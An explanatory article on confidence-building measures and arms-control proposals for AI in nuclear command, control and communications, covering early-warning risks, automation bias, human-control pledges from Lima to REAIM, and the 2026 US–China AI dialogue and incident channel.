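# Confidence-building measures and arms control proposals for AI in nuclear systems

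## How AI enters nuclear command, and what kinds of agreement could limit the risk

Confidence-building measures and arms control proposals for AI in nuclear systems are actual or proposed agreements meant to keep artificial intelligence from making nuclear war more likely. The mildest would only require governments to exchange information or maintain a communication channel. Others would commit them to having a person decide on any use of nuclear weapons, or to accepting limits that a rival could check. Most of the proposals concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, computers and communication links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces.

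The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that a "staggering" number of conventional sensors and networks feed or could feed into them. He also distinguishes NC3, the equipment and procedures, from nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over the weapons. AI can change what passes through the equipment without changing who holds that authority, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

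The nuclear command system has long had to ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Speed and automation tend to help with the first requirement, but the second depends largely on delay, duplication and people who can refuse.

### A nuclear decision, from sensor to launch

The American system has the fullest public record. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows an imagined Russian first strike through that system.

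AI enters nuclear command first through the software that processes data from warning sensors. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track it. The United States wants warning from at least two independent kinds of sensor, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm. Software has sorted these signals since the 1950s, so machine learning extends an old practice. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile.

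A more ambitious project followed in September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to submit AI tools for tracking space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for software that merges satellite imagery, radar data and classified reports and shows the result within five seconds of receiving the data, ideally within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst or straight into an automated workflow. The request covers space and missile threats in general, but such a tool could still shape nuclear warning without anyone having decided to put AI into NC3.

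Next, officers have to judge whether the signals mean an attack. According to Hays, they have 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and only a few for one fired from a nearby submarine. In that time they hold a series of conferences over secure lines, first to assess the data, then to settle the response with the president and senior commanders, and finally to oversee the sending of orders. AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or notice that a sensor is failing. Hays thinks clearer data might even leave time for a longer discussion among more people. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which takes a grasp of the political and military situation that the software may lack.

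The next stage is advising the US president, who chooses from prepared strike options. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, can adapt these options to the crisis. AI would serve here as decision support, meaning software that sorts, summarises or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. It might simulate how an adversary would react to each option, or identify an option that the planners had missed.

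STRATCOM has been open about its interest in AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that advanced AI offers "decision advantage", and that he insisted on a human decision in the loop. In March 2025 he told a Senate committee that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke at the command's annual deterrence symposium about modernising NC3 while integrating AI and autonomous systems.

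If the president orders a strike, he proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted message. It goes out over several satellite and radio channels at once, including very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines. AI could route such messages around jamming, but Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation. AI could also defend the network against intruders, which is one of the few uses inside NC3 that analysts describe as under way. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention AI in NC3 cybersecurity as an area of continuing progress.

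At the launch site, crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock, the permissive action link, that opens only with an authorised code. Designers added these locks partly to slow the process down, and Hays worries that software built for speed would erode that delay. Nobody is seriously proposing to hand over the launch decision to AI. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the idea of giving launch codes to a chatbot a caricature. The publicly known plans for this end of the chain are more modest. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, now spread across about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (August 2026).

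Analysts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp see nuclear uses as a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems. Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit decision to use AI at the critical points of NC3.

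Part of the disagreement is about where nuclear command ends. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting among the parts of the nuclear enterprise that AI has begun to enter. By that broader definition, the trend is clear. A race within NC3 itself is harder to establish from public evidence. Lin observed in mid-2025 that nobody outside government knew how a given country used AI for a given task in nuclear command.

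### Three ways AI could raise the risk

Warning systems have been wrong before. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert.

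Knowledge from outside the sensor data saved the situation. Lin illustrates the need for such knowledge with an American false alarm in 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. He argues that an AI designed to combine all the sensor readings would almost certainly have declared an attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same readings that an attack would produce. Better software might recognise a glint or another familiar kind of error, but it is less likely to recognise unfamiliar ones, since no one has data from a real nuclear attack on which to train or test a system. An adversary could also feed the system false data on purpose.

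The damage a false warning can do depends on how a state plans to respond to it. Some plans allow launch on warning, which means firing missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less need to act on an early signal, whatever software produced it.

A second danger is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. Shanahan expects it to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. Lin imagines a chain in which AI does everything from processing the radar returns to giving the president a high-confidence recommendation. A human still makes the decision, but has only the AI's output to base it on.

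In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (September 2026), Shanahan said that the gravest dangers may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from any direct authority over the weapons. Leaders may not know that AI has influenced their beliefs. A language model might draft part of an intelligence summary that feeds into a broader assessment and then a briefing on nuclear options, which no longer carries a label showing that AI was used. In his 2025 article, Shanahan therefore wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This modest remedy would help only if leaders had time to ask what the disclosure meant.

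The remaining danger can arise without AI in any country's NC3. Missile submarines and mobile launchers deter attack because an enemy cannot find them all, so some would survive to strike back. If AI combined with better sensors could locate them reliably, their owner might fear losing them all in a first strike, and a rival might be tempted to try one. Lin and Shanahan both present this as a conditional risk, and neither shows that anyone can yet track submarines that well. But a government that merely suspects its forces can be found has a reason to put them on higher alert or plan to fire sooner. A promise that humans will make the launch decision would not reduce this danger.

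### Where the human stands

Much of the diplomacy concerns whether a human is "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, takes its definition from a 2012 US Defense Department text. A human is *in the loop* when a weapon cannot engage a target until a person has selected and authorised it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but a person can step in to stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts without a person authorising the target or being able to step in.

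The Pentagon wrote that definition for weapons that engage targets, and it is hard to apply to a chain of sensors, analysts and advisers. Everyone agrees that "the loop" includes the order to launch, but Lin points out that it may not include assessing early warning or recommending targets. A state could keep a person in the loop for the order and still let the warning reach that person through software that no one supervises. All five nuclear-armed states that the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have made some statement endorsing human control, but the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions among them and no active talks on how to implement it.

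### Confidence-building and arms control

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step, such as a notification, a hotline or an exchange of information, that makes misunderstanding between rivals less likely without limiting their arsenals. The classic example is the Moscow–Washington hotline. Messages between the American and Soviet leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. They could see its use without trusting each other much, and it didn't require them to give up any weapons.

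Arms control is an agreed limit on weapons or their use, whether political or legally binding. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory. Checking that another party keeps an agreement is called verification. It suits missiles because they are large objects that inspectors can count, whereas software gives inspectors nothing comparable to count.

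Confidence-building measures and arms control agreements fail in different ways. When one side stops answering a hotline, the other loses a channel and knows it at once, but a state may not discover that its rival has secretly broken a limit until it is already at a military disadvantage. Governments therefore seldom accept serious limits without a way to check compliance. A joint pledge of human control falls somewhere between the two. It counts as political arms control because it restricts how states may use their weapons, but it need not include inspections.

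Such ideas usually reach governments through less formal talks. Track one is negotiation between governments. Track two dialogues are between experts who hold no office and can make proposals that no diplomat could be seen to make. Track 1.5 dialogues include both officials and outside experts, with the officials often attending in a private capacity. Shanahan wants AI and nuclear command on the agenda of all three.

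Formal nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT Review Conference ended that May without a consensus document. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that treaties on the Cold War model can be rebuilt for three nuclear peers, and suggests that agreements on AI may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements.

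Supporters of such agreements disagree about which to seek. Some want rivals to build confidence first through voluntary measures, such as those published in 2021 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Others focus on a shared pledge of human control, which every nuclear-armed state would make. Those with the most demanding position argue that neither will hold in a crisis, and that states need stricter limits on AI in and around nuclear command, with terms that each state can verify.

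## The case for voluntary confidence-building measures

Two governments can disagree about Taiwan, Ukraine and the size of their arsenals and still want to avoid a war that neither chose. *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, bases its case for confidence-building measures on that shared interest. Its model is the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington and Moscow still thought war possible but wanted to prevent one that began by accident or misunderstanding. The 1963 hotline and several later agreements served that interest.

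Voluntary measures suit rivals who distrust each other because neither side loses much if the other cheats. For example, a government might explain how it tests its software or answer a question about one of its drones. Horowitz and Scharre don't expect militaries to forgo AI any more than computers or electricity. They present their measures as ideas to examine, discuss the drawbacks, and don't endorse any particular one.

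Voluntary confidence-building measures tend to fail where states have no clearly shared interest or agreed definitions. The major powers have neither on state behavior in cyberspace, and years of talks about norms there have achieved little. Measures to prevent accidental nuclear war are more promising, since no government stands to gain from such a war.

### Norms, dialogue and testing

The broadest measures are ways for states to communicate about military AI. A government could publish principles for its own use of the technology, as the Pentagon did in 2020, or agree on a code of conduct with other states. Its officers could also talk directly to their foreign counterparts. These steps are meant to keep each side from misjudging the other's AI capabilities and how it intends to use them. A military channel would let one side ask, well before a crisis, whether the other was automating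 part of its nuclear operations, without either having to posture for the public at home.

Officials who want to delay an untested system can also cite published principles within their own bureaucracy. The principles lose their value once a state visibly ignores them. Negotiating a code of conduct also risks prompting states unhappy with the draft to start rival talks, as happened in negotiations over cyberspace.

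A second group of measures concerns test and evaluation, the trials a military runs to establish that a system works reliably before using it. Rivals that each fear the other will field AI first are tempted to cut these trials short. To ease the pressure, leaders could publicly commit to rigorous testing and publish how their test process works while keeping the results secret. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to carry them out without releasing its own. States could also agree on common standards or fund joint civilian research on AI safety, much as the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975 paired American and Soviet scientists.

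The drawback is that a rival who learns to test well will build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether an enemy's AI is worse when it is reliable or when it is prone to accidents. For nuclear warning, reliable AI seems fairly clearly better, because no country is safer when its rival's software might mistake sunlight on clouds for a missile attack.

### Rules for encounters between machines

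In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how the two navies behaved when they met, without limiting which ships they could keep or where they could sail. Ships had to stay well clear of one another, and they could not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing vessel. The agreement also prescribed signals for manoeuvres and for the presence of submarines, and required advance notice of exercises that might endanger others. Officers from the two navies met each year to review incidents, so complaints could be raised there before they became diplomatic disputes.

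Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along these lines for uncrewed ships and aircraft. States would agree on how their drones should act around foreign forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult after an encounter, perhaps over a hotline. Under one possible rule, every state would program its drones to fire only when fired upon, and would say so publicly. The aim is to prevent a clash that nobody ordered, or at least to keep the other side from reading it as deliberate. Such a clash could raise nuclear risk by starting a crisis in which officers have minutes to judge an ambiguous warning.

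The comparison with 1972 holds in some respects. A captain far from home acts on standing orders, much as a drone acts on its program. A foreign crew can also see whether a drone kept its distance without reading its code, so a rule about outward behaviour avoids much of the difficulty of checking software.

A captain can interpret an instruction to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, and can set aside a rule that no longer fits the situation, but a drone will follow its programming even when the situation has changed. If it has lost its radio link, its government can't recall it, even after a ceasefire. When a drone does something alarming, its owner may not be able to explain at the annual meeting why it did so.

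The comparison has a more serious gap for nuclear command, because warning and decision-support software runs inside command centres, where a rival can't observe it. An incidents agreement could make a nuclear crisis less likely, but it wouldn't cover the software that leaders rely on during one.

Two smaller measures serve the same purpose. States could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, so that others know a machine is making the decisions. Pilots already send a similar signal when they tip a wing to show the missiles beneath it, but a marking is easy to fake and a missile is not. "Level of autonomy" is also poorly defined, and even operators have misunderstood the automation in their own equipment. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. Agreement would be hardest where it is most needed,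 because a state that withdraws its drones from disputed waters may seem to weaken its claim to those waters.

History gives some reason to doubt that any such rules would last. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare set out how warships should stop and search merchant vessels. Submarines could not comply without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Diplomats of the period also foresaw the dangers of poison gas and aerial bombing, but the rules they wrote often did not suit these weapons once they had matured. AI is changing much faster than submarines did, so a negotiated text could be out of date before anyone signed it.

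Perry World House, which Horowitz directed when the CNAS report appeared, answered this objection in a November 2026 paper. It argued that how fast AI improves matters less than how fast militaries can absorb it, because working new technology into training, doctrine and routine takes years. It added that many of the testing practices an agreement might refer to are already public because so much AI is commercial.

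The reply is convincing for a warning network that the Air Force has built up over decades, but weaker for the office software around that network, since an analyst can start using a chatbot long before anyone writes doctrine for it. The wording of an agreement also affects how long it lasts. A rule that a drone must keep its distance, or that a person must order a launch, can outlast several generations of software, while one written around a particular kind of model probably can't.

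### The nuclear measures

CNAS lists two measures for nuclear operations, both of them close to arms control.

Under the first measure, nuclear powers would agree to keep strict human control over every launch decision. They would rule out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand" system, which retaliates by itself if an enemy has killed the country's leaders. A malfunctioning machine then could not start a nuclear war on its own. Negotiating it would also give the older nuclear powers a reason to ask newer ones how they make launch decisions.

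Some states might have a real reason to refuse to promise human control. A government that fears a "decapitation" strike may see automatic retaliation as its best deterrent. Leaders who are sure of retaliating also have less need to fire on an uncertain warning, so losing that assurance might lead them to launch earlier. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter to deal with this fear, though the details remain disputed. By most accounts it was only semi-automatic, bypassing the senior leadership but leaving the final decision to a fairly junior officer in a bunker. A loosely worded promise of human control might therefore permit such a system.

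Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do little damage, because most states would sign only if the promise already matched their practice. That makes the measure easy to accept but also means signing would change little in most countries. They see some value even in unilateral statements, which can reassure other governments and make restraint look normal. Several governments have since made pledges of this kind.

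The second measure is a ban on uninhabited nuclear launch platforms, meaning submarines, bombers or fighters that carry nuclear weapons with no one aboard. A crew can refuse an order or physically intervene if software fails or an intruder takes over the communications link. American commanders have favoured keeping crews for this reason. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop" for nuclear missions on the new B-21 bomber.

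The ban would cover only craft that can return. It would exempt one-way weapons such as missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which already travel to their targets without a crew. Whether the ban covered Russia's Poseidon, also known as Status-6, would depend on that distinction. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances.

Whether the ban would cover Poseidon depends on how Russia uses the weapon. If a crewed submarine releases it only after Russia's leaders have ordered an attack, and it then heads straight for its target, it is a torpedo and Russia could sign the ban without giving up anything. The ban would apply if Russia sent Poseidon out in peacetime to wait at sea with its warhead aboard, ready to attack on a signal or come home. In that case, signing would mean giving up a weapon that could stay hidden for long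 periods, survive a first strike on Russia's bases and pass beneath American missile defences. Other countries would no longer have to worry about an armed vehicle at sea with nobody aboard to stop a false command.

Horowitz and Scharre found the public details about Poseidon too unclear to tell which description fits. A workable ban would have to regulate both how Russia builds the vehicle and how Russia uses it, because the same vehicle could do either job. Horowitz and Scharre also argued in 2021 that a ban would be easier to reach while no state had deployed such a platform. That advantage has shrunk since October 2025, when President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had launched a Poseidon from a submarine and started its reactor.

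### How track two talks prepare the ground

In track two dialogues, experts can try out an idea and drop it without consequences for their governments. They can also learn which terms the two sides understand differently. The CNAS report describes this freedom as both the strength and the limit of such talks, since the participants can't commit their governments to anything. Their influence comes later, if officials take up an idea or the experts themselves enter government.

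The best-known dialogue on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in 2019 and brings together former officials, retired officers and technical specialists. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. The participants have compiled a shared glossary of AI terms, which matters because a lack of agreed definitions helped hold back the talks on cyberspace.

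In September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author each suggest steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Publishing such proposals together lets officials in each country see what a well-connected expert on the other side is willing to support in public.

It is harder to show that the dialogue has changed policy. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, after the dialogue had discussed military AI for five years. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having had some influence, but the two governments had other reasons to agree. Links between the dialogue and government are easier to see in people's careers. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese army, publicly called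 for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. He later joined the Tsinghua centre. Horowitz moved into government, working on emerging technology policy at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024.

An older case gives better evidence that such talks can matter. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In the 1960s, American participants argued at these meetings that missile defences would only push each side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found it absurd to limit a defensive weapon, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that did so. Historians still debate how much the scientists contributed, but the scientists had certainly made the argument familiar in Moscow before negotiations began.

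### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The United States and China have adopted measures close to those in the CNAS report. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

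*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House and Chinese announcements about the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons.

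Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Sharing test methods closely resembles the openness about testing that Horowitz and Scharre had suggested, although Bessent was speaking of AI models in general, not weapons.

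It is unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks, and Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But this was a conversation between leaders rather than a session of the dialogue, for which the governments had announced no separate date by 17 November. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary, still listed the session as due that month.

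The incident channel is also unfinished. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

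Chinese accounts suggest that the negotiators know about these gaps. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. Yuyuan Tantian, which had spoken to people close to the talks and to leading participants in track two dialogues, expected the November session to cover how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly to report them. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the unresolved issue is who decides that an incident threatens national security, and Beijing doesn't want Washington to set the threshold alone.

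Huxiu also retells a CNN story that in spring 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Huxiu links the incident to the new channel because CNN published its story two days before the Manhattan talks, but neither government has confirmed a connection.

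If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States could have used a working incident channel to explain it to Beijing within minutes, before Chinese commanders had to guess whether the United States was starting something larger. The channel would not have caught the mistake, because the Americans believed their own report until one of them checked it. They probably would not have used it to warn Beijing about a raid they had just called off, either.

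Measures that rely on dialogue assume that Beijing would answer, but in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Horowitz and Scharre concede that dialogue is hardest when states most need it. They also note that dangerous incidents at sea and in the air continued even though the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014.

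But rivals don't always ignore hotlines. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the Moscow hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft leaving his carriers were going to help the ship, not to join the war. The message was useful because the Soviets could already see the aircraft and needed to know what they were for.

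Some measures also work without communication between governments during a crisis. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to limit the use of force along their disputed border. Those agreements did not prevent the deadly clashes of 2020, but soldiers on both sides mostly kept to the practice of not using firearms, which CNAS says probably lowered the death toll. The soldiers already knew the rule and could follow it without instructions from their capitals. The US–China incident channel is not yet backed by comparable rules, so it can help in a crisis only if someone in Beijing or Washington decides to use it.

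## The case for a shared pledge of human control

Supporters want the nuclear-armed states to start with a joint promise that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, and leave more difficult measures for later. Each government can make this promise in advance and keep it alone, whereas a hotline is useful only if the other side answers. Supporters argue that the promise requires almost no sacrifice, since no leader wants to give up the decision, and that a joint statement would create a norm, a standard of conduct that governments expect of each other even without a treaty.

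Two former American officials explain the reasoning in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast. Chris McGuire, who worked on the pledge at the White House, thinks leaving the first decision to the president has little downside beyond "a very stressful few minutes". The United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, so an automatic system would add a lot of risk for little benefit. McGuire expects AI to improve early warning and doesn't want to keep it out of NC3. A narrow pledge appeals to him partly because it doesn't restrict that use.

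Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, accepts that AI will probably outperform tired human analysts at some tasks, but he regards nuclear use as a political decision. A president has to judge whether the enemy's population would keep fighting and what would happen at home. If analysis alone were enough, Vaddi says, governments could have fed their war plans into a computer long before modern AI.

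### From a Washington commission to Lima

The pledge began with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In early 2021 the commission recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to talk to Russia and China separately about AI and crisis stability.

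McGuire, who had worked with the commission, proposed a similar statement inside the government in mid-2021. He remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea weird and asking why anyone would let AI decide. By his account, the sentence got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because officials had more important things to worry about.

Britain published its version first, in June 2022. It promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, and urged other nuclear powers to do the same. That August, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to the NPT Review Conference. According to the Arms Control Association, the three promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The Posture Review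 followed in October with similar wording, which covered the president's decisions to begin and to end nuclear use.

Bringing in China took two more years. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited Beijing and Moscow to match the Western commitment. That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they signed nothing. Vaddi wouldn't call it an agreement, but he considers it a win in diplomacy with China when both governments include the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. Scharre and Depp call Lima a "valuable first step" and think much work remains.

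Other governments have since made their own statements. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep the relevant weapons under their control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that humans would continue to make its nuclear decisions, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. The United States, Russia and France each addressed human control in their national reports to the 2026 NPT Review Conference.

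The American report matters most because in it the Trump administration renewed a commitment that Biden's officials had written. This is some evidence that the pledge can survive a change of government.

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, or from North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. Analysts disagree about whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would follow orders given in advance.

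### What the different wordings allow

The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 working paper also covers what informs that decision, such as warnings and advice, and what executes it, such as the transmission of orders.

Suppose a country installs software that scores each radar track for how likely it is to be an incoming warhead. When enough tracks score highly, the software recommends a response, such as firing the country's own missiles before the warheads arrive. Whether the country breaks the pledge depends on how it uses the software and which text of the pledge it has accepted.

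| How the country uses the system | Lima wording (2024) | Wording of the 2022 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Officers check the scores and the recommendation before the president sees them | Allowed | Allowed |
| The scores go straight to the president and nobody checks them | Allowed | Forbidden if scoring tracks is "critical" to informing the decision |
| The president receives a recommendation that no adviser has reviewed | Allowed | Forbidden if recommending a response is "critical" |
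| The system launches missiles itself once the scores pass a threshold | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the Lima wording, a country would keep its pledge even if its president had only five minutes, one screen and a recommendation that no other human had examined. The 2022 wording would probably require a person between the radar and the president, but it is unclear how much that person could do, because the signatories have not defined "critical" or "involvement". A government might argue that the radar scores aren't critical, since satellites provide a second warning. It might also count an officer as involved if he has ten seconds to confirm a score and always does so because of automation bias. Neither text sets a standard for the software's accuracy or testing.

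The two wordings also differ on what happens after the decision. Vaddi imagines a president approving a strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and hitting their targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system has that kind of autonomy today. The Lima wording would allow such a system, because the president would still have decided to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording would rule it out if choosing the targets counts as critical to executing that decision.

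Congress has gone further on this point. Its defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi takes this to mean that a regional commander with delegated authority would also have to be in the loop. But the principle concerns execution, so it would not stop unchecked radar scores from reaching the president.

McGuire has a narrower view of what the pledge should protect. He insists that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that once they are launched, "all bets are off" and AI might make some later decisions about their use. Neither the Lima text nor the 2022 working paper contains an exception for later decisions.

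The national statements are no easier to compare. In its 2026 report, the Trump administration promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The promise omits the phrase "all actions critical to", so readers could take it to require a human at every step or just one person somewhere in the process. Russia's report gives human judgement "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", which could easily allow a semi-automatic system such as Perimeter. Russia also opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

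### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have extended the pledge beyond the nuclear-armed states. The Netherlands and South Korea started them to discuss military AI more broadly than existing talks on autonomous weapons allowed. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 50 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action" that mainly encouraged further discussion.

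The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with 20 clauses. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that 61 of the 96 participating countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. The Blueprint repeats the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons almost exactly, but adds that it does not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world without them. This addition probably helped non-nuclear states support human control without seeming to accept nuclear weapons.

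China joined the ministerial discussion in Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima. Beijing may have been willing to promise human control over the final decision but not over everything that informs it. It may also have objected to some other clause, or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

Reactions to the Seoul summit were mixed. Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, saw progress from "shared understanding" towards action. In RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, criticised the Blueprint for having no guidance on implementation and no institution to carry it out. He suggested that each of the five host countries lead a working group. He still valued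 the nuclear clause, because a binding treaty may never come and states may have to rely on norms instead.

Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and that the United States and China did not. Delegates blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies for some of the reluctance. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised the organisers, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

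The American refusal looks like a retreat from the summits more than from the nuclear pledge, which the United States renewed at the NPT conference three months later. But a norm is weaker when each state words it separately than when states adopt it together, and the nuclear powers no longer seem likely to do that through REAIM.

### The P5 process

The P5 process seems the natural place for a joint pledge, since it includes all five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Senior officials or technical experts from the five have met informally since 2010, under a rotating chair, to discuss nuclear doctrine and ways to reduce risk. None can impose anything on the others, so a joint statement needs the consent of all five.

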